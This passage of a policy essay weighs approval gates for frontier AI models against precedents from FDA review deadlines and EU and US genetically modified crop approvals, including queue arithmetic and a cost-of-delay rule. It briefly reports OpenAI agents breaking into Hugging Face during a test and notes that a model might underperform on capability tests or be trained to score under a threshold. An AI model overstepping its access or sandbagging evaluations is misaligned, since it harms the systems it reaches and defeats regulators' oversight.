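Deadlines can lead officials to approve too quickly. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The agency had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. After the 1992 change, the most important drugs had a six-month deadline. Among those still under review, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as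 in the fourth, a rush that had not occurred before 1992.

They then compared what happened to 337 drugs from the deadline years after approval, taking account of the disease, how new the treatment was and the company's experience. The comparison was between drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline and all the others:

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline |
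|---|---|
| New boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug label | 3.27 times as high |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times as high |
| Company stopped selling a dosage form | 1.54 times as high, not significant |

These drugs also had significantly more safety alerts. Companies withdraw few drugs for safety reasons, so the withdrawal figure is less certain than it looks. The FDA may also have left difficult cases until last, which would make deadlines appear more harmful than they were. Patients who got good drugs sooner may have gained more than other patients lost.

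When the FDA missed one of these deadlines, the company still could not sell the drug without approval. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that the main penalty for missing a deadline on any one drug was criticism from investors, analysts and patient groups. If a missed deadline automatically allowed a frontier model's release, reviewers who ran out of time would have to either refuse the model without good evidence or let it be released before they finished the review. Letting them pause the clock would help, but officials could abuse the pauses, as the long Czech review of GA21 maize suggests. Hiring more reviewers would be safer than shortening the review.

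### Judges, auditors and staged release

Anthropic's draft bill would have a federal judge decide whether to stop a model. Federal judges serve for life, so an unpopular ruling would hurt them less than it would hurt a minister. The Commerce Secretary could also go to court more readily, because a judge who refused the request would share the blame for any later disaster. The disadvantages for safety are that judges rarely understand the technology well and that a dangerous model would stay on sale during the hearing.

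If private auditors approved models, politicians could keep even more distance from the decision. *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl et al., 2023) examines media coverage of EU policies on the financial and migration crises. Governments received a smaller share of the blame when they had delegated a task to an independent body, and people assigned less blame overall when that body was outside the government. An auditor might therefore approve models that no minister would dare to approve.

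An auditor hired by a developer may fear losing a client more than making a mistake. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Anthropic's draft would forbid payments that depend on an evaluator's findings, but a developer might still choose a more lenient evaluator the next time. Making auditors liable for disasters would discourage leniency, but it might make them as cautious as officials.

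Staged release lets an official approve a model for a few users first, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5. The first approval is easier to reverse, so in Carpenter's terms officials have less reason to wait, and the first customers' use provides new evidence. Staged release also lets officials choose who gets access first, which people may resent. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

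A small trial may miss dangers that appear only when millions of people use a model. Follow-up work can also lapse once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised studies five years later. Staged release also works only while the developer controls access. Once the developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can reliably recall every copy.

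### Published reasons

An official who publishes the evidence behind an approval can later show that the decision was reasonable at the time. Officials should also have to publish the evidence behind refusals and delays. EFSA's opinions on GM crops are public, but a government that abstains doesn't have to explain what further evidence would change its vote. If officials had to publish a reason each time they extended a review, developers and outside experts could challenge weak reasons.

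Some findings would have to stay secret, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Officials might also order unnecessary tests to make their published reasons look more thorough. A law could limit this by stating in advance which tests a model must pass. If something went wrong with a model that had passed, the official who approved it could point to the law. Lawmakers would then share the blame if the tests were too easy, which gives them a reason to leave the standard vague.

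## Can an approval process keep pace with frontier models?

A review that takes a few weeks could keep pace with frontier models, but one as slow as the EU's GM crop reviews could not. The EU took almost five years on average to approve a GM crop, while the most capable AI model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks. An approval office for AI would also have to decide what counts as a new model, because developers keep changing models they have already released.

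### How long GM crops waited

*Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) measured how long crops took to get through the European and American approval systems up to 2015. The totals include time regulators spent waiting for a company to answer questions, because the crop was still off the market.

| Stage | EU, 1996–2015 | US, 1988–1997 | US, 1998–2015 |
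|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety review | 263 days with a national authority | 1,110 days of field trials | 1,614 days of field trials |
| Safety review | 929 days | 210 days | 889 days |
| Committee votes and Commission decision | 594 days | None | None |
| Whole process | 1,763 days | 1,321 days | 2,467 days |

The stages don't add up exactly because dates were missing for some crops. The table can't show which system was slower. The American count starts when a company first asks to plant a field trial, whereas nearly all the European applications were for imports and could reuse trial results from abroad. The European figures also cover only crops that the EU approved, so they leave out applications that were still pending.

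Voting and the Commission's decision took about a third of the approval time in Europe. If governments had approved every crop immediately, the average wait would still have been more than three years, although EFSA spent part of that time answering questions from governments that opposed the crops. In the United States, where no committee voted, the average safety review still became four times as long.

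American reviews of GM crops have remained slow. The Department of Agriculture is supposed to decide within 180 days, but none of the 30 reviews it finished between 2015 and 2025 met that deadline, and only eight took less than 360 days. These figures come from *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations*, by The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that wants the department to speed up.

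### Seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 AI tests into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and no model after GPT-4 held it for 100 days. The median length of these later leads was about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the increase is within the margin of error, so counting only clear improvements would make the leads somewhat longer.

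A new leader arrived every 49 days on average, so dividing a review's length by 49 estimates how many times the lead would change before the review ended. The table does this for 18 days (how long the June order kept Fable 5 offline), 90 days, and five years (close to the EU's average for GM crops).

It also shows how many newer models Anthropic would have had ready if a review of Fable 5 had begun on 9 June 2026. The company's next three large models were Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, an average of one every 35 days.

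| Length of review | End of a review begun on 9 June 2026 | Expected changes of lead | Newer large models from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 27 June 2026 | 0.4 | None |
| 90 days | 7 September 2026 | 1.8 | Two |
| Five years | June 2031 | 37 | About 52, if the summer's pace continued |

The last row is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether developers will still release models this often in 2031. If a review as long as the EU's average for GM crops ended in early December 2026, it would have begun in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out.

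The count of Anthropic's models depends on the definition of a successor. It leaves out smaller models such as Claude Sonnet 5, which came out on 30 June (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). But Opus is a separate line that Anthropic recommends for everyday work, so only Fable 5.1 directly replaced Fable 5. It came out 84 days after Fable 5, six days before a 90-day review would have ended. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

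A model can also remain useful after a better one appears, especially if it is cheaper. If every developer had to wait 90 days, customers would get each model later, but the review would not put any developer behind a rival.

Unequal waits would do more damage. According to the Breakthrough Institute, American regulators received two applications for GM maize in 2020 and decided one in 2023 and the other in 2025. If two equally good AI models had waited that differently, the lead among frontier models would have changed about 15 times between the first approval and the second. Developers would therefore want reviews to be predictable as well as fast.

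Developers in other countries might not have to wait for approval. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. A 90-day American review would use up less than half the average gap. A review longer than seven months would often let a Chinese developer release an equally capable model first.

### What a regulator needs to know

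Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. They argue this works for drugs because regulators can identify the product and the company responsible for it, measure its risks with tests, and observe its development and testing. They doubt frontier AI meets these conditions yet, though they think it could later.

#### An identifiable product

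A frontier model is easier to change after approval than a drug, whose molecule stays the same. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can give it new abilities or weaken its safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell note that such changes also make it harder to collect evidence about risk. Regulators can combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug, but reports about differently modified models may not be comparable.

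Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like the versions before them, differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). A regulator would therefore have to approve the model and its safeguards together. Each change to a safeguard, such as the stronger classifier Anthropic trained for Fable 5 in June, could then count as a new product.

Added tools can change what a model does without changing the model. In November 2026 alone, Anthropic's *Release notes* list new features that let Claude read a user's bank balances, send files to other apps and, on business plans, work in desktop applications. Goel writes in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Fable 5.2 can also coordinate more than 1,000 AI agents at once and delegate simpler work to smaller models. Testing the model by itself might miss what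 such a group of agents could do.

A regulator could not realistically review every change, since Anthropic offers a version of its desktop app that updates about once a day. The regulator would have to decide which changes matter, and developers would have reason to describe theirs as minor.

#### Identifiable firms

Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so regulators can easily find them. It is harder to decide who should apply for approval when another company fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools. That company may have created a new risk, but it usually knows less than the original developer about how the model works and has fewer people to test it.

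Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai did this in June 2026 with GLM-5.2, which is on Epoch AI's list. Thousands of people could modify such a model, and many would have no compliance department for a regulator to deal with. Cheaper training methods could also let many more small developers build powerful models.

#### Tests that measure the risk

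AI testers have no equivalent of the established checks for a drug's side effects. They rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators use to see whether banks could survive a crisis. Such tests failed before the 2008 financial crisis because nobody had included a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teams can likewise miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

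Regulators can spend years learning from patients who take an approved drug, but developers release frontier models so quickly that regulators would have only weeks or months to learn from one before deciding on its successor. Findings about the old model might not apply to the new one.

Drug regulators save time by using surrogate endpoints, early signs that a treatment works. For example, they may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. An AI regulator could test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, instead of waiting for an attack. This would be quick, but AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, so a bad score might not mean that serious harm was likely.

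#### Development and testing that others can observe

A company that tests a new drug on people in the United States must register it with the FDA, and hospitals and outside statisticians usually take part in the trial. An AI developer can train and test a model on its own computers without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that cloud companies could report large training runs, because these need so much computing power. Fine-tuning needs far less and would be easier to hide.

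Inspectors could look inside the companies instead. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners at American agencies, but no comparable workforce exists for AI.

An approval gate at release would also not cover what developers do with models internally. Thieves could copy an unreleased AI model, and the developer's own staff can use it immediately, whereas a failed drug on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which a gate at release would not have prevented.

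Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for operating the data centres where they take place. A slow gate that covered only release could make the problem worse. If approval for release took five years, a developer's employees could be using models far more advanced than any that outside researchers had been able to examine.

The conditions for drug approval took decades to develop. From 1906 the American government could remove dangerous drugs from sale, but it gained a general power to review new drugs before sale only in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Drug regulators learned as pharmacology and statistics improved, but AI regulators would have to learn while the product changed several times a year.

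### Exemptions and queues

Delay hurts a company more when its product becomes outdated quickly. A GM maize variety can still sell after a review that takes years, but a frontier model might have only a few months in which customers would pay extra for it. AI developers would therefore have more reason than seed companies to fight for exemptions, and would start sooner.

Companies can also threaten to leave. In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move its plant science division from Europe to the United States because of regulatory delays. It had waited 13 years for approval of its GM potato, according to an opinion article in Policy Options. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth report in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important* that the EU's share of global agricultural research investment fell from a third in 1995 to less than 8% in 2014. They blame precautionary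 rules, though their figures come from the pesticide industry and other changes in farming may have contributed to the decline. An AI developer could leave more gradually, by releasing each model in other countries first.

Officials might find it easier to refuse a model that would soon be out of date. The developer could submit a better one within weeks, so a refusal would look less drastic than a permanent ban on a crop. But they would then have another application to review.

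A queue could form in this way even if nobody disagreed about the science or the politics. Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, shows how large it would be:

L = λW

The average number of applications under review (L) equals the rate at which they arrive (λ) times the average time each review takes (W). Anthropic released a large model every 35 days in the summer of 2026. If each review took 90 days, the office would be reviewing an average of 90 ÷ 35, or about 2.6, of that company's models at once. OpenAI, Google and Meta are also releasing models rapidly, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*. If five developers kept up Anthropic's pace, the office would be reviewing about 13 models at once. If each review took five years, it would be reviewing about 260.

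The formula assumes that the office finishes reviews as fast as new applications arrive. Suppose instead that developers submit 20 new models a year and the office can complete 24 reviews, a third of which end in refusal. If every refused model comes back in a revised form, the office approves only 16 models a year, and the backlog grows by four a year even though the office can complete more reviews than there are new models.

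Developers might shorten the queue by withdrawing older models once they had better ones, but reviewers would then have spent weeks on a product that nobody wanted to sell. This happens less often with GM crops, because a company may still want permission for a maize variety ten years after inventing it.

Frequent applications could also help the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies behave well towards the FDA partly because they will need its approval for future drugs. An AI developer that had to seek approval every few weeks would have even more reason to be honest about its test results.

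### Approving the developer

A regulator could license a developer for several years and let it release models without a separate review of each one. Inspectors would check how the developer tests its models, protects them from theft and responds to incidents. The continuous verification in the FRONTIER Act resembles this, although a developer would not need a verifier's approval to release a model.

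From 2017 to 2022, the FDA ran a pilot programme to test whether good development practices at medical software companies could replace part of the review of their individual products. Nine companies took part, including Apple and Samsung. The FDA concluded that it would need new legal powers to run such a system.

A careful company can still make a dangerous product. American aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Inspectors might similarly approve an AI developer's procedures without noticing that a new model had made them inadequate.

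Officials would also find it hard to revoke a large developer's licence, because millions of customers might lose access to all of its products at once. If renewals became political, one refusal could do more damage than years of delay to a single model. New developers would have no track record, so they might still have to wait for individual reviews while OpenAI and Anthropic released models without them.

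### Approving planned changes

The FDA can approve some changes to a medical device before the company makes them. Congress confirmed this power in December 2022, and two years later the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI. The company submits a plan that describes the changes, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

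For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as accuracy stayed above a set level. The software would still do the same job, so the FDA would know what to measure.

AI developers could use such plans to repair faults, strengthen safeguards and perhaps make a model faster. This would prevent the worst outcome of a slow gate, in which a developer has a fix ready but needs permission to install it. The plans would work less well for new frontier models, because a general-purpose model has no single use and developers can't always predict what it will be able to do after more training. Approving a plan broad enough to cover the next model could amount to approving that model unseen.

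Small changes can also add up. If a plan allowed each update to raise a model's score on a hacking test by 3%, ten updates could raise it by 34%. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every version with the model it originally approved, not with the previous version.

### Reviewing only the most capable models

A regulator could also save time by giving every model a short test and fully reviewing only those that crossed a capability threshold. The threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help, or to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon.

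From 2020, the US Department of Agriculture reviewed GM crops in two stages. It first looked at basic information about each crop, then examined in detail only those that raised concerns. It reviewed crops about twice as fast as under the old rules, according to the Breakthrough Institute. A federal court struck down the new system in December 2024, and the department went back to the old one.

The department also has a quick route for many gene-edited crops, which shows how a threshold can be based on the wrong thing. A plant edited to tolerate a weedkiller can get through quickly, while one that gets the same trait from another species' gene may face a long review. Farmers might spray both the same way and end up with the same resistant weeds.

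Thresholds based on computing power, like those in the EU's AI Act and the American bills, have a similar weakness. They don't measure what a model can do, so a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold. A capability test avoids that problem, but a developer could train a model to score just under the limit, or a model might perform worse in the test than it could in use.

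A capability threshold would also save less time each year. Once one model could break into well-defended networks, most later frontier models probably could too, and soon all of them would need a full review. The regulator could raise the threshold if better defences had made the old danger manageable, but officials would have to accept an ability they had recently treated as alarming. If several departments had to agree on the new threshold, any one of them could block the change, and every new frontier model would still need a full review.

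## If AI risks are real, is delay still the costlier mistake?

If a frontier model has even a small chance of causing a catastrophe, a short delay would probably be a less harmful mistake than releasing it too soon, as long as the review could find the danger. A delay of several years would be much harder to justify, because rivals would probably release something similar in the meantime. With GM crops, the harm a review could prevent was smaller, and the evidence of safety kept growing while governments waited.

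### The usual lesson from GM crops

Critics of Europe's GM rules argue that the harms people feared never came, while the delay did damage. Ludlow and colleagues count 4,485 official risk assessments of GM crops from 1994 to 2019 and report that every credible one found the crops no riskier than ordinary ones. They also cite a study of Australia's moratorium on GM canola, which estimated that the moratorium caused about A$485 million in economic losses and led farmers to apply an extra 6.5 million kilograms of pesticide ingredients.

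The GM crops that reached the market have such a good safety record partly because they had passed tests for risks such as allergies. In the mid-1990s, the seed company Pioneer dropped a soybean containing a Brazil nut gene after tests showed that it could trigger nut allergies. Critics have a stronger case against the years of waiting that followed a favourable assessment than against the testing itself.

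### What did the bans cost?

Hansen and Wingender (2022), in *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, estimated what the world lost in 2019 because most countries banned farmers from growing GM crops. They used data on 60 crops in 120 countries and made three comparisons at once:

- yields before and after a country allowed a GM crop
- countries that allowed it and countries that did not
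- crops with GM varieties on the market, such as maize, and crops without them, such as wheat

The last comparison accounts for the possibility that a country approving GM maize was also improving its farms in other ways, which should have raised its wheat yields too.

Ten years after approval, yields of the GM crops were about 40% higher than they would otherwise have been. Hansen and Wingender calculate that GM crops added $39 billion to the value of the world's harvest in 2019, and that lifting all the bans ten years earlier would have added another $69 billion.

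| Crop | Fall in 2019 world output if no GM varieties had existed | Rise in 2019 world output if no country had banned them |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 33% | 13% |
| Maize | 7% | 28% |
| Rapeseed | 2% | 26% |
| Soybeans | 5% | 4% |

Cotton had already achieved most of its potential because nobody eats it, so growers could export it without special permission.

Earlier studies disagree about yields. One found that yields rose with GM planting, while another found no significant effect but a large increase in the area farmed. The National Academies saw no sign that GM crops had sped up yield growth in the United States. Hansen and Wingender's results can explain this, because in rich countries with cold winters only cotton yields rose. American farmers plant the other GM crops mainly because they make weeds and pests cheaper to control.

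Europe's loss in yields was therefore probably modest. Sub-Saharan Africa would gain most from lifting bans on GM crops, and many African governments keep them partly to protect exports to Europe, so European politics may have harmed African farmers more than European ones.

The $69 billion is still a rough figure. It values the extra crops at existing prices, although larger harvests would push prices down. It also assumes that farmers in countries with bans would gain as much as farmers elsewhere with similar climates and incomes. Choices, a magazine on agricultural economics, points out that evidence about yields can't by itself answer people's concerns about health, the environment or trust in regulators.

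### The dispute over Golden Rice

Scientists modified Golden Rice to produce beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. They compared introducing the rice in 2002 with introducing it in 2012. They used pessimistic assumptions about how well it would work, assumed farmers would adopt it gradually, and gave less weight to later benefits. If later benefits are given equal weight, the loss was about 2 million years.

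Their other main figure is $199 million a year. For waiting to make sense, the Indian government must have believed the rice would bring at least that much extra cost, so the figure is not a measured loss.

Critics dispute the starting date. In The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe but farmers may not plant*, the researchers Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover call the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly". The first version contained far too little beta carotene. Scientists fixed that by 2005, but the new genes lowered the rice's yield, and breeders had to start again with another version. Field trials didn't show that this version grew adequately until 2017.

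Stone and Glover add that nobody had shown Golden Rice helped malnourished children, who often eat too little fat to absorb vitamin A. Meanwhile, the Philippines halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes. Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists had caused the delay (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016).

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators approved one genetic insertion at a time, which would have made developing several versions in parallel very expensive, so breeders worked on them one after another. They also noted that their estimate was for India, where vitamin A deficiency remained severe.

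Both sides could be partly right, since costly rules can slow breeding even if no activist intervenes. But the 1.4 million figure applies only if the rice was ready in 2002 and worked as hoped. If breeders would have needed until 2017 under any rules, regulation did India no harm in the decade that Wesseler and Zilberman studied.

The later delay is easier to attribute. The Philippines permitted commercial growing in July 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice (2024), the government's rice institute. The Supreme Court was still reviewing that decision in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

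### A rule for comparing the two mistakes

A simple rule shows when delay is worth its cost. Delay pays when

p × q × H > B × d

The letters stand for:

- p, the chance that the product would cause grave harm
- q, the chance that a review would prevent that harm
- H, the size of the harm
- B, the benefit lost for each month of delay
- d, the number of months

The left side is the harm that a review would prevent on average, and the right side is the cost of waiting. Dividing both sides by q × H gives the lowest chance of harm at which delay pays:

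p > (B × d) ÷ (q × H)

In an invented example, a GM crop would do $10 billion of damage if it were dangerous, and a review has a 50% chance of preventing that damage. The review takes 60 months and each month of delay costs $50 million, so waiting costs $3 billion. If the crop is dangerous, the review prevents $5 billion of damage on average. Delay is therefore worth its cost only if the chance of danger exceeds 60%, and nobody would sensibly apply to sell a crop that risky.

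Suppose that an AI model might do $1 trillion of damage, and a review again has a 50% chance of preventing it. The review takes three months, and each month of delay costs $2 billion. Waiting therefore costs $6 billion, twice as much as for the crop, but the possible damage is 100 times as large. Delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1.2%.

If rival models would cause much of the damage anyway, and holding back this model prevented only a fifth of it, the threshold would rise to 6%. The table adds two more invented cases, one in which the review is worse at finding the danger and one in which it takes as long as the crop's review.

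| Invented case | Cost of delay | Average harm prevented if the danger is real | Delay pays if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 60-month review | $3 billion | $5 billion | 60% |
| AI model, three-month review | $6 billion | $500 billion | 1.2% |
| The same, but 80% of the harm would come through rivals | $6 billion | $100 billion | 6% |
| As above, but the review prevents the harm only one time in 20 | $6 billion | $10 billion | 60% |
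| 80% through rivals, 50% chance of prevention, 60-month review | $120 billion | $100 billion | Never |

In the last row, waiting does more harm than the review could prevent, even if the model were certain to cause the damage. The usual lesson from GM crops, that delay is the worse mistake, therefore still holds for AI if a review lasts for years and rivals carry on.

The p in the rule is the chance that one particular model causes grave harm. The AI researchers surveyed were estimating the risk from all future AI, so their answers are far too high to use as p. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the next 100 frontier models, each would carry about 0.1%. That is below the 1.2% threshold, although the catastrophe those researchers had in mind would cost far more than $1 trillion.

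### What the rule leaves out

#### Harm that nobody can undo

As in Carpenter's model of drug approval, waiting is worth more when officials can't undo a mistake. Economists call this extra worth option value.

Wesseler and Zilberman included the value of waiting for more information in their calculation. They assumed that the Indian government expected to learn the truth about Golden Rice in about ten years and thought its fears were equally likely to be right or wrong. Such a government should count each dollar of feared permanent harm as about $1.63. By the same formula, a government that expected an answer within six months should count each dollar as about $1.97.

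Officials therefore have more reason to wait three months for a test result than ten years for a controversy to settle. But Wesseler and Zilberman note that opponents can use this to their advantage by raising new fears just before a decision, when the promise of an early answer makes waiting look most attractive.

Delay can also do permanent harm. About three-quarters of the health benefits in the Golden Rice estimate came from preventing deaths and lasting damage to children's eyes.

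#### What people learn by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might also do great damage through misuse. In the model, society should usually adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because misuse could do more damage as the technology improves.

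Their main assumption is that society learns about the risks over time. If nobody learns anything during a delay, the delay only postpones the benefits and the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman's results support gradual adoption more than a single yes-or-no decision. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors. Under such a policy, a company might use a new model to write advertisements long before a utility could use it to run a power grid.

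#### Unknown probabilities

The rule needs a value for p, but nobody can calculate the chance of an event that has never happened. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written about this problem for two decades. He accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof is no reason to put off precautions, but rejects the strong form, which requires precautions whenever harm is possible. Refusing a technology carries risks too. A ban on GM crops, for example, could leave people with less food. The strong form would therefore forbid every choice, including doing nothing.

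Sunstein also defends a separate principle for catastrophes, under which governments should take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously and may spend more to avoid it than the average loss would justify, much as people buy insurance. If officials can't assign probabilities, they may sometimes choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He limits this to cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it doesn't cost too much or create a comparable danger.

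His main assumption is that officials can tell a credible catastrophe from an imaginary one. Carpenter and Ezell, drawing on his work, warn that a test exercise ending in the world's destruction does not justify the strictest possible rule. Officials would also have to consider how people would respond to the danger.

Delaying an AI model also has a frightening worst case. A less careful developer might release a similar model first, or people might die of a disease that the withheld model could have helped to cure. Sunstein's principle favours delay only if the danger of release is clearly worse than these dangers.

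#### Lives that AI might save

Money is a poor measure of a delay that causes deaths. If each month's delay of the invented AI model also caused 1,000 deaths, and an analyst valued each life at $10 million, the monthly loss would rise from $2 billion to $12 billion, and the threshold from 1.2% to 7.2%. Wesseler and Zilberman deliberately chose a low value, $500, for a year of healthy life in India. A higher value would have made the delay of Golden Rice look much more expensive.

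Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied how much risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for the growth AI might bring. His answer depends heavily on how much people value becoming richer once they are already rich. A fairly large risk can be worth taking if they value it highly, but almost no risk is worth taking if extra wealth soon stops mattering much to them.

Medical benefits change this, because people could then die because of delay as well as because of AI. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years and AI could add 40 more. Counting only years of life, that person would gain on average from using AI as long as the chance of dying immediately was below 50%. Anyone who also cared about future generations would accept much less risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

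Jones's main assumption is that growth and danger come together, so people can get more growth only by accepting more danger. An approval gate is meant to separate the two by stopping dangerous models and letting useful ones through. If it worked, people could get the same benefits with much less risk.

#### Products that nobody develops

A slow review can also discourage companies from developing the next product. Galasso and Luo, cited in Gans (2024), found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. A gate for AI might similarly reduce investment in future models, and the rule would leave out that loss because it includes only the benefits of the model under review.

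### Objections to delaying AI models

#### The review may not find the danger

If reviewers can't detect a dangerous model, delay provides little safety. In the invented example, the threshold rose from 6% to 60% when the chance of preventing the harm fell from one in two to one in 20. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a test can mislead if its questions were in the training data. Testers also tend to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

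Delay can help even if the review finds nothing, provided people use the time. When Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners for security work, those partners had a chance to repair software before attackers could get the model. A three-month wait for approval would not help in this way unless someone did that work in the meantime.

#### Harm can come before release

A gate at public release can't prevent harm that happens while a developer is training or testing a model, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. If half the danger arose before release, the gate could prevent only half as much harm, and the threshold in the basic example would double to 2.4%.

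A release gate would still be useful, because some of the worst risks depend on many people having access. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can't usually get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use.

#### Careful developers may lose to careless ones

Delay could increase the danger if it gave an advantage to developers who avoid the review. Carpenter and Ezell warn that unreported or foreign development could undermine a national approval gate. If a three-month wait made a careless rival half a percentage point more likely to cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, that would add $5 billion to the cost of delay and raise the basic threshold from 1.2% to 2.2%.

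How serious this is depends on how long the review takes and who has to go through it. A rule covering every model sold in a large market would also delay foreign developers who wanted customers there, but it would not delay a foreign army or criminals. A three-month wait is shorter than the average American lead over China, but a wait of several years is not.

#### Opponents of GM crops also predicted catastrophe

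In the invented crop example, raising the possible damage from $10 billion to $1 trillion lowers the threshold from 60% to 0.6%. Anyone can therefore make delay look sensible by imagining a large enough disaster.

In 2014 Taleb and several colleagues argued that GM crops carried a risk of irreversible damage worldwide and that no benefit could justify taking it. When the Philippine appeals court blocked Golden Rice, it cited conflicting scientific views and "potentially severe and grave threats" to people and the environment, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*.

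A predecessor's good record is weaker evidence about a new frontier model than about a new GM crop. A new GM maize usually resembles one that farmers have grown for years, whereas developers build each frontier model to do things its predecessor couldn't. Testers have also directly measured some of AI's dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, while nobody demonstrated a comparable ability in GM maize.

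These differences justify taking the risk seriously, but not assuming that the worst predictions are right. Some caution about GM crops was reasonable in 1996, before thousands of assessments had been done. It became less reasonable as the evidence accumulated, but Austria never changed its vote.

Genetic research also offers an example of precaution that worked. In the 1970s, scientists who had begun to combine DNA from different organisms stopped some of their own experiments because they didn't know the risks. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to use stricter containment for riskier experiments. American health authorities issued guidelines the next year. According to Ludlow and colleagues, the guidelines changed many times as scientists learned more, and most new research no longer takes place in fully contained laboratories.

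Scientists could adjust those rules because they had agreed on what they were trying to find out. An approval gate for AI would need a similar agreement, such as a stated result that would shorten the review or end it for a whole class of models. Gans likewise recommends rules that can adapt, and concludes that the best regulation depends on the size of the possible harm relative to the benefits.

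### Would a politicized gate refuse the right models?

Even if the risks justify an approval gate, a politicized one might not reduce them. The rule favours delay only when review has a good chance of preventing the harm, and that requires refusals to depend on how dangerous each model is.

Suppose that developers submit 100 models, two of which would cause a catastrophe. A gate that follows its testers' advice refuses five models, including one of the dangerous ones. A politicized gate refuses 20, choosing them by the developer's nationality or political connections. If those factors are unrelated to danger, the politicized gate will stop 0.4 dangerous models on average and block 19.6 harmless ones. It refuses four times as many models as the first gate but prevents less than half as much harm.

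The votes on GM crops resembled the second gate, because differences between countries explained the votes far better than differences between crops. If a committee voted on AI models in the same way, the public would learn very little from its refusals about which models were dangerous.

Politics also affects how long a review lasts. Hansen and Wingender report that Bolivia and Colombia let companies carry out risk assessments and field trials at the same time, and approved GM crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peru required companies to finish one step before starting the other, opposition grew in the meantime, and the attempt to introduce the crops failed. Similarly, a review of an AI model that politicians expected to take three months could last much longer if opponents used those months to organize.

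Some people would prefer even a gridlocked approval gate to none. Suppose that every major country delayed the hypothetical AI model for five years, that no rival could release a similar one, and that researchers used the time to remove the danger completely. If waiting cost $120 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of damage if the danger was real, it would be worthwhile for anyone who put the chance of catastrophe above 12%. But this requires competing countries to stop together and researchers to solve the problem within the five years.

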